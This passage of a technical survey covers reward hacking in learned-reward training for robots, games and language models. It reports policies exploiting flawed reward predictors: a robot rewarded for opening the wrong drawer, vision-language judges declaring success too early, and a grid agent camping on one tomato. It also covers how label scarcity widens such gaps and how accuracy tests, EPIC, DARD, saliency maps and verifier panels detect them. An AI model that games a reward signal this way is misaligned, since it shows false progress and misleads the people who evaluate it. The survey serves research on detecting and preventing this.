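The researchers' own fix needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator re-renders the eight frames with every object not named in the instruction back in its initial position, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer where it started, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept most of their score.

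Three training runs with the edited frames raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the Franka arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

Two controls help explain the repair. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, so new images alone do not account for the benefit. Training on a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would have cancelled the reward.

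The repair assumes that the robot should get no credit for moving objects the instruction doesn't mention. That suits these two tasks but could cause trouble if the robot must first clear away an unmentioned obstacle, because the edited video would put the obstacle back. The repair also requires a simulator that can restore and change past states, which rules out training directly on a physical robot.

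The evidence for the whole effect is similarly narrow. Policies were fully trained on only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and the robot trials cover only the drawer task. The experiments are still unusually well controlled, with a true reward for comparison, repeated runs and predictions fixed in advance. They establish that rising success can hide a growing failure, but not how common this is among the many tasks for which teams now use visual rewards.

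### Success declared too early

A vision-language model can also reward a robot for handling the right object before the task is complete. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL, without robot-specific training, to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. In the Assemble-Nut task, the robot has to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The model often reported success before the nut was in place, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked it up.

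When they trained a policy on these verdicts alone, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded at the task in any of five runs. This failure is simpler than the one with the wrong drawer because anyone who measured success would have noticed it.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts training. A person labels a few successful demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments, to show when each one reaches success. Cutting every demonstration off at each time step then gives many short clips, most of which end before the task is complete. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong verdicts and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

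$$\text{true negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true positive rate}.$$

The weight is small because false positives are the greater danger. The team ran the 100-step search ten times per task and kept the best result.

On a task that involved picking up and placing a can, the model given the original instruction reported success in 26.1% of clips in which the task was unfinished. The best new instruction reduced this to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognized fell from 100% to 68.8%. Under the formula, the new instruction scores 1.007, and one that made the model always answer "no" would score 1.000. The objective therefore barely distinguishes a useful reward from no reward at all. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a search rarely recovers once it reaches the always-no answer, which is one reason to repeat the search.

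The new instructions describe what success should look like. One requires the white mug to be fully under the coffee machine. Some are false but still work, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper makes it look red to the model.

In simulation, the new instructions improved policies' success rates by up to 40%, and on one task the policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Most of the other visual rewards compared, including RoboReward, led to no meaningful success on these tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the new instruction did as well as one trained on a hand-written test of success. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

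The zero false positive rate comes from the same demonstrations that the search used, and every clip shows a skilled robot on its way to success. None shows the robot manipulating the wrong object or dropping the right one beside its target. The method therefore targets success verdicts that come too early, and a policy in training could still find other false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the camera view or lighting changes.

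### When the video is imagined

When a policy trains inside a learned world model, errors in the generated video can show a success where the real attempt would fail, and even a perfectly accurate reward model would reward it. Wan and colleagues use the term outcome preservation to mean that a generated attempt succeeds or fails as the real one would. Without it, they point out, a policy appears to perform better than it really does.

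The world-model methods by Jiang, Wang and their colleagues try to limit such errors by shortening the imagined attempts or generating each apparent success twice. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate how unreliable each generated attempt is, given the robot's actions. Attempts estimated to be unreliable then have less influence on the policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this produced consistently better policies than existing methods.

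The unreliability model learns from three hand-designed signals: differences in image features, inconsistent depth and deviation from the expected trajectory. *HaWMPO* acknowledges that these signals may not capture every kind of error in a world model, and that longer real-world tasks remain largely untested. The unreliability model is also trained separately from the world model, so it may adapt slowly as the policy changes.

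Combining a world model with a learned reward can work well. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer with a world model called DreamZero, success rose from 20% to 70%. But checking that the predicted video is accurate doesn't correct a reward model that misjudges accurate video. If a world model correctly predicts that the robot will open the upper drawer, the attempt passes the check, and Robometer may still wrongly score it as a success.

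## How fewer labels widen the exploitable gaps

Robometer learned from more than a million trajectories and still rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so a large training set does not rule out exploitable errors. A small one makes them more likely because some situations get no labels and others get so few that chance can push the reward estimate far from the truth. The predictor can also keep relying on a spurious feature because too few labeled examples contradict it.

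### Situations missing from the labeled set

Suppose that in 0.5% of episodes, an object slips from a robot's gripper while the arm hides it from the camera. The chance that *n* independently drawn episodes include no such case is

$$(1-0.005)^n.$$

A situation that occurs in 1 of every 200 episodes will be missing from a set of 50 labeled episodes 78% of the time, from a set of 500 about 8% of the time, and from a set of 2,000 about 0.004% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one example takes about 600 episodes, or in general about three divided by the situation's frequency. Real tasks have many rare situations. If there are 20 independent situations, each this rare, 500 episodes will miss at least one of them 82% of the time.

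These figures apply only to the behaviour that produced the labels. A policy that earns high predicted reward from the hidden slip will learn to cause it in nearly every episode. If the labeled behaviour never includes that situation, collecting more labels from it cannot help, and the density-ratio bound gives no protection.

A labeled set can have many frames but cover few episodes. In the lifting task by Xu and Denil, 50 trajectories of 400 steps gave 20,000 labeled states. Suppose the hidden slip occurs in one in 200 episodes and lasts 40 steps, so that it makes up 0.05% of all frames. If the 20,000 frames were independent draws, they would include about ten examples of the slip and would almost never miss it entirely. But 50 random episodes would miss it 78% of the time, because the frames that show it are concentrated in a few episodes.

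Frames from one episode also share the same starting position, lighting and course of events. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for such clustered data. If each episode has *m* frames and the correlation between two frames of the same episode is ρ, then *N* frames are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, the 20,000 frames are worth about 100. Even with ρ = 0.1, they are worth only about 490.

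The number of comparisons can also overstate how many different situations the labels cover. Tien and colleagues used labeled sets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, which were all the possible pairs of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories. The largest set has 67 times as many pairs as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories. If a situation occurs in 0.5% of trajectories, a random sample of 324 would miss it about 20% of the time.

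### Estimates that rest on a few labels

Even when every option has labels, the winner's curse favours the options that chance has overrated. An option here can be an action, an outcome or a whole way of behaving. Suppose all options are equally good and each label is a score with a random error of standard deviation 1. Averaging *k* labels reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the largest of *n* independent errors is on average at most

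$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{k}}.$$

The table gives the actual averages.

| Number of options | 1 label each | 10 labels each | 100 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 0.32 |

Increasing the number of options from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the largest error, while cutting the labels per option from 100 to one multiplies it by ten. Labels are rarely spread evenly. If 999 options have 100 labels each and one has a single label, that option has about a 37% chance of being the most overrated. A neural network's estimate for one option also depends on the labels of similar options, so its estimate for an option with few labels may be more or less accurate than one based on that option's labels alone.

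Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that a single label on a poor action can mislead several common training methods. Their example has one decision with three actions. Action 1 has a true reward of 1 and action 3 a true reward of 0. The labeled set contains *N* comparisons. Each one compares action 1 with action 3 with probability 1/*N*, and action 1 with action 2 otherwise. The proof has three steps:

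1. The probability that action 3 appears in exactly one comparison is (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N*−1), which is at least 1/*e*, or about 37%.
2. The annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, so action 3 wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27%.
3. Both happen with a probability of at least 1/(*e*(1 + *e*)), or about 10%. The only evidence about the worst action is then a win over the best one.

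The proposition covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward predictor. Making action 3 more likely relative to action 1 always improves the fit to that single comparison, so training raises action 3's probability as far as the rules allow. In the version where action 2 is also worthless, the best permitted policy chooses action 1 in 58% of cases, and the learned policy chooses it in 42%. DPO penalizes moving away from the initial policy, but here training still raises action 3's probability.

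The proposition assumes that no action can be more than *e* times as likely as another. It also assumes that the method is given the right settings for actions 1 and 2, so the failure occurs even with that advantage. The most important assumption is that action 3 becomes rarer as the labeled set grows, so that it appears about once whether there are ten comparisons or ten thousand. If it kept a fixed share of 1%, 1,000 comparisons would include about ten examples, and a misleading majority would be much less likely. More labels can therefore still help, but a large total does not prevent errors about an action that hardly appears in it.

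A separate predictor has the same weakness. If action 3 wins its only comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as that action's predicted reward rises, and only regularization or early stopping limits the increase. Rashidinejad and Tian also prove the reverse case, in which a good action loses its only comparison and training worsens a policy that was already the best permitted one.

### Too few counterexamples

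In the earlier example of the boxes, the usual comparison, a large red box against a small blue one, depends only on *a* + *b*, the sum of the predictor's weights on size and colour. An unusual comparison, a large blue box against a small red one, depends only on *a* − *b*, since the predicted probability of choosing the large box is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a-b)}}.$$

If 1% of the comparisons are unusual, only about ten labels in a set of 1,000 help distinguish the effect of size from that of colour. The other 990 refine the predictor's estimate of the sum, which was already clear.

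Suppose the annotator cares only about size but chooses the correct box 73% of the time. The fitted predictor gives colour more weight than size whenever most of the unusual labels are wrong. The chance of this is 27% with one unusual label, 12% with five and 0.7% with 25. If unusual pairs make up 1% of comparisons, getting 25 of them takes about 2,500 random comparisons. A designer who suspects the problem can instead show the annotator 25 unusual pairs and get the same protection with a hundredth as many comparisons.

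### Experiments with different numbers of labels

The Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues is the broadest comparison of label counts for control tasks. They trained agents on 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, reducing the initial batch of 500 proportionally. The effect of adding labels depended on the game and on whether the agent also learned from expert demonstrations.

| Game | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
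|---|---|---|
| Hero | Score rises | No benefit |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Score rises | No progress |
| Q\*bert | Score rises | Lower with 6,800 labels than with 3,400 |
| Beamrider | Score rises | Peaks with few labels, then falls |
| Enduro | No rise | Score rises |
| Pong | Solved with very few labels | Solved with very few labels |
| Breakout, Seaquest | No clear trend | No clear trend |

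These results are for the simulated annotator. With human labels, performance in Pong also improved significantly as the number of labels grew. Without demonstrations, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the average score from 40 to 100 in Breakout, from 1,400 to 1,600 in Enduro and from 800 to 1,000 in Seaquest. But it lowered the score from 4,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q\*bert. Breakout scores varied especially widely between runs, so much of the gain there may be due to chance.

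Demonstrations often made more difference than labels. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. If an agent never reaches the rewarding parts of a game, its clips offer little to compare, so labeling more of them does little to improve the predictor.

These comparisons measure only the final score, so they cannot show whether a low score came from exploitation or from a predictor that gave too little guidance. The team's test with frozen predictors found exploitation in three games, but it used only the full schedule of 6,800 labels, so it does not show how much worse exploitation would be with 1,133.

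Ibarz and colleagues also tried to make up for missing labels by using unlabeled frames as training data. Their semi-supervised technique trains a network to match the outputs of an averaged copy of itself on those frames. The predictor needed almost as many labels as before, and training became less stable. They suggest that the technique may not suit Atari images, or that reward may change too abruptly between similar images. A network's predictions can be consistent and still wrong, so this kind of training cannot by itself correct a confident false positive.

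*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used far fewer labels on eight simulated control tasks. Policies trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The paper also tested 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated comparisons, and with 1,400 the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, as mentioned earlier. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where they worked better. These tasks have simple rewards, at most quadratic in the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and the predictor kept receiving labels throughout training. As with the Atari schedules, the paper compares true returns and does not measure exploitation separately.

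Tien and colleagues report both the predicted and the true return at each label count, so their experiments measure the gap between the two. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Measure | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Test accuracy | 0.939 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| | True return | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 |
| | Success rate | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
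| Feeding | Test accuracy | 0.891 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| | True return | −153.0 | −45.4 | −27.4 |
| | Success rate | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | Test accuracy | 0.869 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| | True return | −56.6 | −68.0 | −47.2 |
| | Success rate | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

At all three dataset sizes and on all three tasks, the predictor gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to a policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter was much better. More pairs helped greatly in Feeding, though the robot still failed in 40% of attempts. They barely helped in Itch Scratching, where the predictor never learned the combination of conditions that makes a scratch count. In Reacher, the largest dataset led to the lowest true return, although success rose slightly.

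Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft must land safely. The true return was −5,496 with the smallest set of labels, −6,272 with the middle one and −747 with the largest, compared with 179 for training on the true reward. In all three cases, the predictor gave the bad policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward.

HalfCheetah is the exception because a shortage of labels created the exploitable error and more labels removed it. With 780 pairs, the predictor scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the better policy at 1,101. With 7,140 pairs the two scores were almost equal, and with 52,326 the better policy scored far higher. The true reward is mostly forward speed, so ordinary trajectories contain the information needed to correct the error. In Feeding, few trajectories go behind the head, and collecting more from the same source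 adds such cases slowly.

When a simulated annotator made occasional mistakes, policies appeared to get worse as the number of labeled pairs grew, even though the share of wrong labels stayed close to 3%. Larger predictors tended to produce worse policies when trained on the smallest set, as would be expected if they were freer to fit chance patterns in the data.

### Label counts and the strength of optimization

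Language models allow cleaner measurements because researchers can use a large fixed reward model in place of the human. This "gold" model labels the training data for a smaller predictor and then provides the true reward for any answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this design to measure how the true reward changes as optimization against the predictor increases. It found that, for predictors with 12 million parameters, more labeled data led to higher gold scores and less exploitation.

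The study also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold score, while a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially. The predictors therefore lacked information rather than training time. This threshold does not carry over to other tasks, since the simulated robots learned well from 700 comparisons. Above 2,000 comparisons, performance improved with more data, but the study found no simple formula for this trend like the one for predictor size.

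Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now offer such a formula. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of them are suitable for any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward is at most

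$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit holds because staying close to its starting point restricts how strongly a policy can select. The second comes from counting the labeled answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which a fraction *p* are suitable on average. The labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives an average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed the gain from picking the best labeled answer. The paper also constructs a procedure that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when *M* and *K* are large, and noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

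Because of the logarithm, the gain grows very slowly with the number of labels. With *p* = 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons, 4.5 for 10,000 and 4.9 for 100,000. The formula also suggests optimizing until *K* is about ln(*pM*). For 1,000 comparisons that is 6.9, the divergence of a policy that produces only the kind of answer its starting policy gave once in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 comparisons, the policy can be narrowed to the kind of answer given once in 10,000 attempts. Optimizing further cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the predictor's errors.

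To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held for different predictor sizes and noise levels.

The theory is only a rough guide for robots and games. It assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so a label never misleads the predictor about an unlabeled answer. This leaves out bad extrapolation and spurious features, which may explain why the theory predicts steady improvement where Tien and colleagues found almost none. The theory also assumes that the compared pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their rewards, so a team that picks comparisons using what it has already learned could do better than the bound.

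### Placing labels where the reward is wrong

Choosing labels for variety alone may not be enough. Ibarz and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of expert clips to cover more of each game, but performance did not change. Expert clips rarely show an agent exploiting a mistaken reward, so the comparisons probably included few of the examples most useful for training the predictor.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues place their labels more deliberately in Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from a hand-written reward *h* and learns a correction *g*:

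$$\hat r(s,a,s')=h(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here *s′* is the state that follows the action. A hand-written reward may be right almost everywhere and still produce terrible behaviour because it overrates a few transitions. Correcting those errors should take fewer labels than learning the whole reward.

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and asks an annotator to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the policy exploits an error, its trajectories contain the overrated transitions, and the reference trajectories provide a contrast. PBRR then fits *g* by minimizing

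$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\overline{\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]}_{\text{agree}}+\lambda_2\,\overline{g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2}_{\text{disagree}},$$

where the bars denote averages and *g*(τ) is the total correction over a trajectory. The first term is the usual preference loss. The second keeps the correction small on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks as the annotator does. Where the two disagree, the third discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so training mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one.

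For example, suppose the hand-written reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second out of 100 actions. PBRR compares the bad action with the reference policy's mediocre choice and lowers the bad action's reward after one label, so the best action now ranks first. Choosing pairs at random takes 50 comparisons on average before the bad action appears.

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues' study and on a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Each round used 361 simulated preferences for traffic and the grid world, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, PBRR had a substantially higher true return than every alternative on all tasks except traffic, where it matched a predictor learned from scratch. In a later check with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative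 in at least one round on the three tasks other than traffic. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR on any task once labeling had begun.

The grid world also shows how a predictor learned from scratch can go wrong even with plenty of labels. The predictor was trained on 1,800 preferences, including many pairs in which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes. As a result, it learned to reward every step spent on a tomato cell, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The resulting policy moved to one tomato and stayed there.

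PBRR's rewards also worked well for training new policies from different random starts, with returns near the best achievable on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. Training for longer than during the repair improved the pandemic policy further but eventually made the glucose policy worse, which suggests that some exploitable errors remained.

PBRR depends on having a useful hand-written reward. When the researchers replaced that reward with a random neural network in the grid world, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. It can also stop too early, because it leaves the reward unchanged once the hand-written ranking agrees with the annotator's, even if there is better behavior that neither policy has produced. Its label counts are small only in relative terms. At the speed of the Atari annotators, labeling one round of the pandemic task would take more than eight hours, and those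 annotators compared short clips rather than whole simulated epidemics.

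## Why accuracy tests miss exploitable errors, and which tests find them

Most teams check a reward predictor by holding back some labels and measuring how often the predictor agrees with them. The held-back labels come from the same behaviour as the rest of the labelled set, so this test measures accuracy on that behaviour and not on the behaviour the policy learns in training.

Accuracy can change even when nobody optimizes against the predictor. Wan and colleagues cite the GE-Sim 2.0 project, which ran one success model on recorded robot video and on a world model's video of the same tasks. Accuracy differed by eight points, which the project attributes to artifacts in the world model's video. Wan and colleagues also ask developers to report false positives and false negatives separately. Suppose a test set has 180 successes and 20 failures. A predictor that recognizes every success but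 accepts half the failures is 95% accurate, yet a policy trained on it gets full reward for half of such failures.

Checking for a high correlation with the true reward is not much safer. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with a policy from early in training and 30 with the policy that had the highest flawed reward. The correlation between flawed and true reward was lower for the later policy but still high, even though reward hacking occurred. Only the traffic task that rewarded average speed had a negative correlation. Each correlation compares episodes of the same policy, so it can stay high while the true reward of all the episodes falls.

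### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, a researcher can compare it with the predictor directly. But two rewards can have very different values and still lead to the same best policies, for example if one is twice the other or they differ only by potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance that ignores such differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC is a pseudometric, so two different functions can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for recognizing equivalent rewards.

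The calculation starts with a coverage distribution, a collection of transitions (*s*, *a*, *s′*) on which to compare the two rewards. The next step removes any shaping from each reward *R* by computing

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma M,$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for moving from state *x* to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and *M* is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. The last step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution and converts it to a distance:

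$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The adjustment cancels the effect of shaping in a small example with two states, 0 and 1, a single action, γ = 0.9 and a reward that is zero everywhere. Shaping with a potential of 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 changes the reward to 0.9 for moving from 0 to 1, −1 for moving back, 0 for staying in 0 and −0.1 for staying in 1. If both states are equally likely, the average reward is 0.45 from state 0, −0.55 from state 1 and −0.05 overall. The adjusted reward for moving from 0 to 1 is 0.9 + 0.9(−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9(−0.05), which is zero, and the adjusted rewards for the other three transitions are also zero.

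Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where ‖*r*‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. *K* is another density ratio. It limits how much more often the best policy for either reward makes a transition than that transition appears in the coverage distribution. Even with *K* = 1, γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 16, on a scale where earning 1 at every step adds up to 100. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of these policies makes, there is no guarantee at all. *STARC* (2023) goes further and proves that no metric of EPIC's kind is sound, meaning that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the range of returns policies can achieve.

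Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward called Mirage to test how much the coverage distribution matters in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near one distant spot than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with three learned predictors. A policy trained on the true reward has a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture of both | True return of a new policy |
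|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial imitation | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random actions rarely reach the distant spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so with data from either one, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the good predictor learned from preferences. The mixture often gets around the wall and then strays from the path, which reveals the error. EPIC also detected the flaw in the predictor learned by adversarial imitation. The policy trained alongside that predictor behaved well, with a return of −5.4, which hid the fact that the predictor could not train a new policy. The retraining test of McKinney and colleagues is designed to detect this failure, but EPIC found it without training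 anything.

### One predictor, two distributions

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Tien and colleagues came close to this with their labeled sets, which mixed expert actions with random ones. They measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards both on the labeled behaviour and on the behaviour seen during policy training.

| Predictor | Distance on labeled behaviour | Distance during policy training |
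|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The predictor trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on clean labels when measured on the labeled behaviour, but it was farther away on the behaviour seen during policy training and led to much worse policies. These differences in distance are only about 0.03, averaged over three runs of the feeding task, so this comparison alone is modest evidence. Network size had a clearer effect. The larger network looked slightly better on the labeled behaviour, but its distance during policy training was 0.707, which means its rewards had essentially no correlation with the true ones.

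Testing on the labeled distribution did reveal one kind of error, a missing input. When the feeding predictor had no information about the food, its distance on the labeled behaviour was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a predictor with all the inputs. A missing input distorts the predicted reward even for ordinary attempts, whereas an error that matters only behind the person's head barely changes the reward for those attempts.

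Tien and colleagues also measured how far each policy had moved from the labelled data, which does not require the true reward. They estimated the KL divergence in both directions, using the same kind of classifier as in their penalty experiment. For the feeding task, the two estimates summed to 4.7 with clean labels, 13.2 with noisy labels and 45.7 with the food hidden. A large value is a sign that the predictor's accuracy figure may no longer apply, but it does not reliably identify the worse predictor. In one of the four comparisons between clean and noisy labels, the noisy labels gave the smaller divergence.

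### Keeping the comparison to possible transitions

EPIC has another weakness when one of the rewards is a neural network. Because the adjustment pairs states at random, it asks for the reward of transitions that could never happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A predictor has seen nothing like this in training, so its answers are arbitrary and can distort the whole distance. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which changes only the adjustment:

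$$\tilde R_T(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m_T(s')-m_T(s)-\gamma M_T(s,s').$$

Here $m_T(x)$ averages only over moves to states that can follow *x*. A simulator or a learned transition model supplies these states. $M_T(s,s')$ is the average reward for moving from a state that can follow *s* to one that can follow *s′*. A single move may not connect those two states, but they are close together. Shaping cancels out as before.

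In the Reacher arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward predictor trained by regression with one trained on preferences. New policies trained with the regression predictor had true returns of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for the preference predictor. EPIC and DARD both measure a predictor's distance from the true reward, so the better predictor should score lower. With coverage from random actions, EPIC ranked the two in the wrong order (0.182 for regression and 0.165 for preferences), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.050 and 0.064). The order was the same with coverage from an expert. DARD also needs a transition model, and a learned one worked nearly as well as the simulator in most cases.

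DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. It also works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny time steps and earns reward for its distance to a goal. The adjustment then removes most of the real signal and leaves the predictor's noise. Because DARD samples close to the coverage distribution, it would presumably miss an error like Mirage's whenever EPIC's coverage does.

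### Looking inside the predictor

Saliency maps can test a reward predictor without access to the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* computed them by taking the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel, and also by blurring each region of the image in turn and recording how much the predicted reward changed. In a small grid world, an agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal that appeared in one of two corners. The predictor was given one image from before each move and one from after it. A correct predictor must use the first image to locate the goal, but the saliency map showed that this predictor's output barely depended on that image.

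The researchers therefore guessed that the predictor gave a reward of 1 whenever the second image showed no goal. They tested this by editing images. When they erased the goal, the predicted reward was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached it. When they put a goal in each corner, the predicted reward was close to 0 even if the agent covered one of them. Ordinary test episodes could not have revealed this error, because in them the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

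The saliency map did not show whether the error would affect a policy's performance. In a new version of the grid with two goals, the predicted rewards were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers note that the same predictor would fail if some object in the grid removed the goals, since the agent would head for that object. In the Atari game Seaquest, the predictor relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier without the display. Removing the display lowered the return of a policy trained on the predictor from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the true reward fell even further, from 1,746 to 934, so the map is of little use for predicting how a policy will perform.

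A saliency map can also suggest the wrong explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined an agent playing Breakout whose saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlight did not follow. Saliency maps are therefore best used to form guesses, which researchers can then test by editing the inputs.

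The size of a derivative can also be misleading. For the spinning arm in Reacher, the derivative for joint velocity was only slightly positive. The problem became clear when Tien and colleagues also plotted how much each input varied over the policy's trajectory. That plot required a policy that had already found the exploit.

### Comparing policies with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies instead of bad rewards. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. A detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the current situation. Its score is either the mean or the range of these differences.

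The test covered four traffic problems and the pandemic task, with 10 to 23 policies each. The AUROC, the probability that a bad policy scores higher than an acceptable one, ranged from 45% to 89%. No detector did well on every task. One based on the mean difference reached 89% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45% on the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing. One based on the range reached 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a traffic task. The mean-based detector may have done poorly on the pandemic task because the bad policies there differed from the trusted one mainly at a few decisive moments, such as when they first imposed restrictions, and averaging over all moments hides those differences.

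The samples are small, and the researchers made the task easier by leaving out policies that were hard to classify. The flawed rewards were also hand-written formulas rather than learned predictors. More fundamentally, the detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, so they may also flag a policy that has found a better solution. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers add a detector to the training objective, the policy will be optimized against it too.

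### Scoring each checkpoint with a separate panel

Wan and colleagues propose a test that compares predictors with each other. They use the word verifier for anything that scores robot behaviour, including a reward predictor. At each checkpoint, a team scores the policy's attempts with the verifier used in training, passes the accepted ones to a panel of verifiers that played no part in training, and reports the share that the panel rejects. The team also scores the first and last checkpoints with both and reports

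$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}},$$

the panel's gain divided by the training verifier's gain. If the training verifier's average score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.2, so the panel confirms a fifth of the improvement. The survey recommends reporting both gains as well, because the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small.

The survey cites no robot study that has carried out this proposal. It does cite an experiment with language models in which an independent panel did not confirm the gains from a weak verifier, and the gap between their assessments grew as training continued.

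The panel is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training verifier. If three verifiers each accept 30% of failures independently, all three accept only 2.7%. But if they all mistake the same failure for success, adding more verifiers that share the error does not help detect it. If training leads the policy to that failure, both scores rise, their ratio stays near 1, and the panel rejects fewer attempts, just as it would if the policy were improving.

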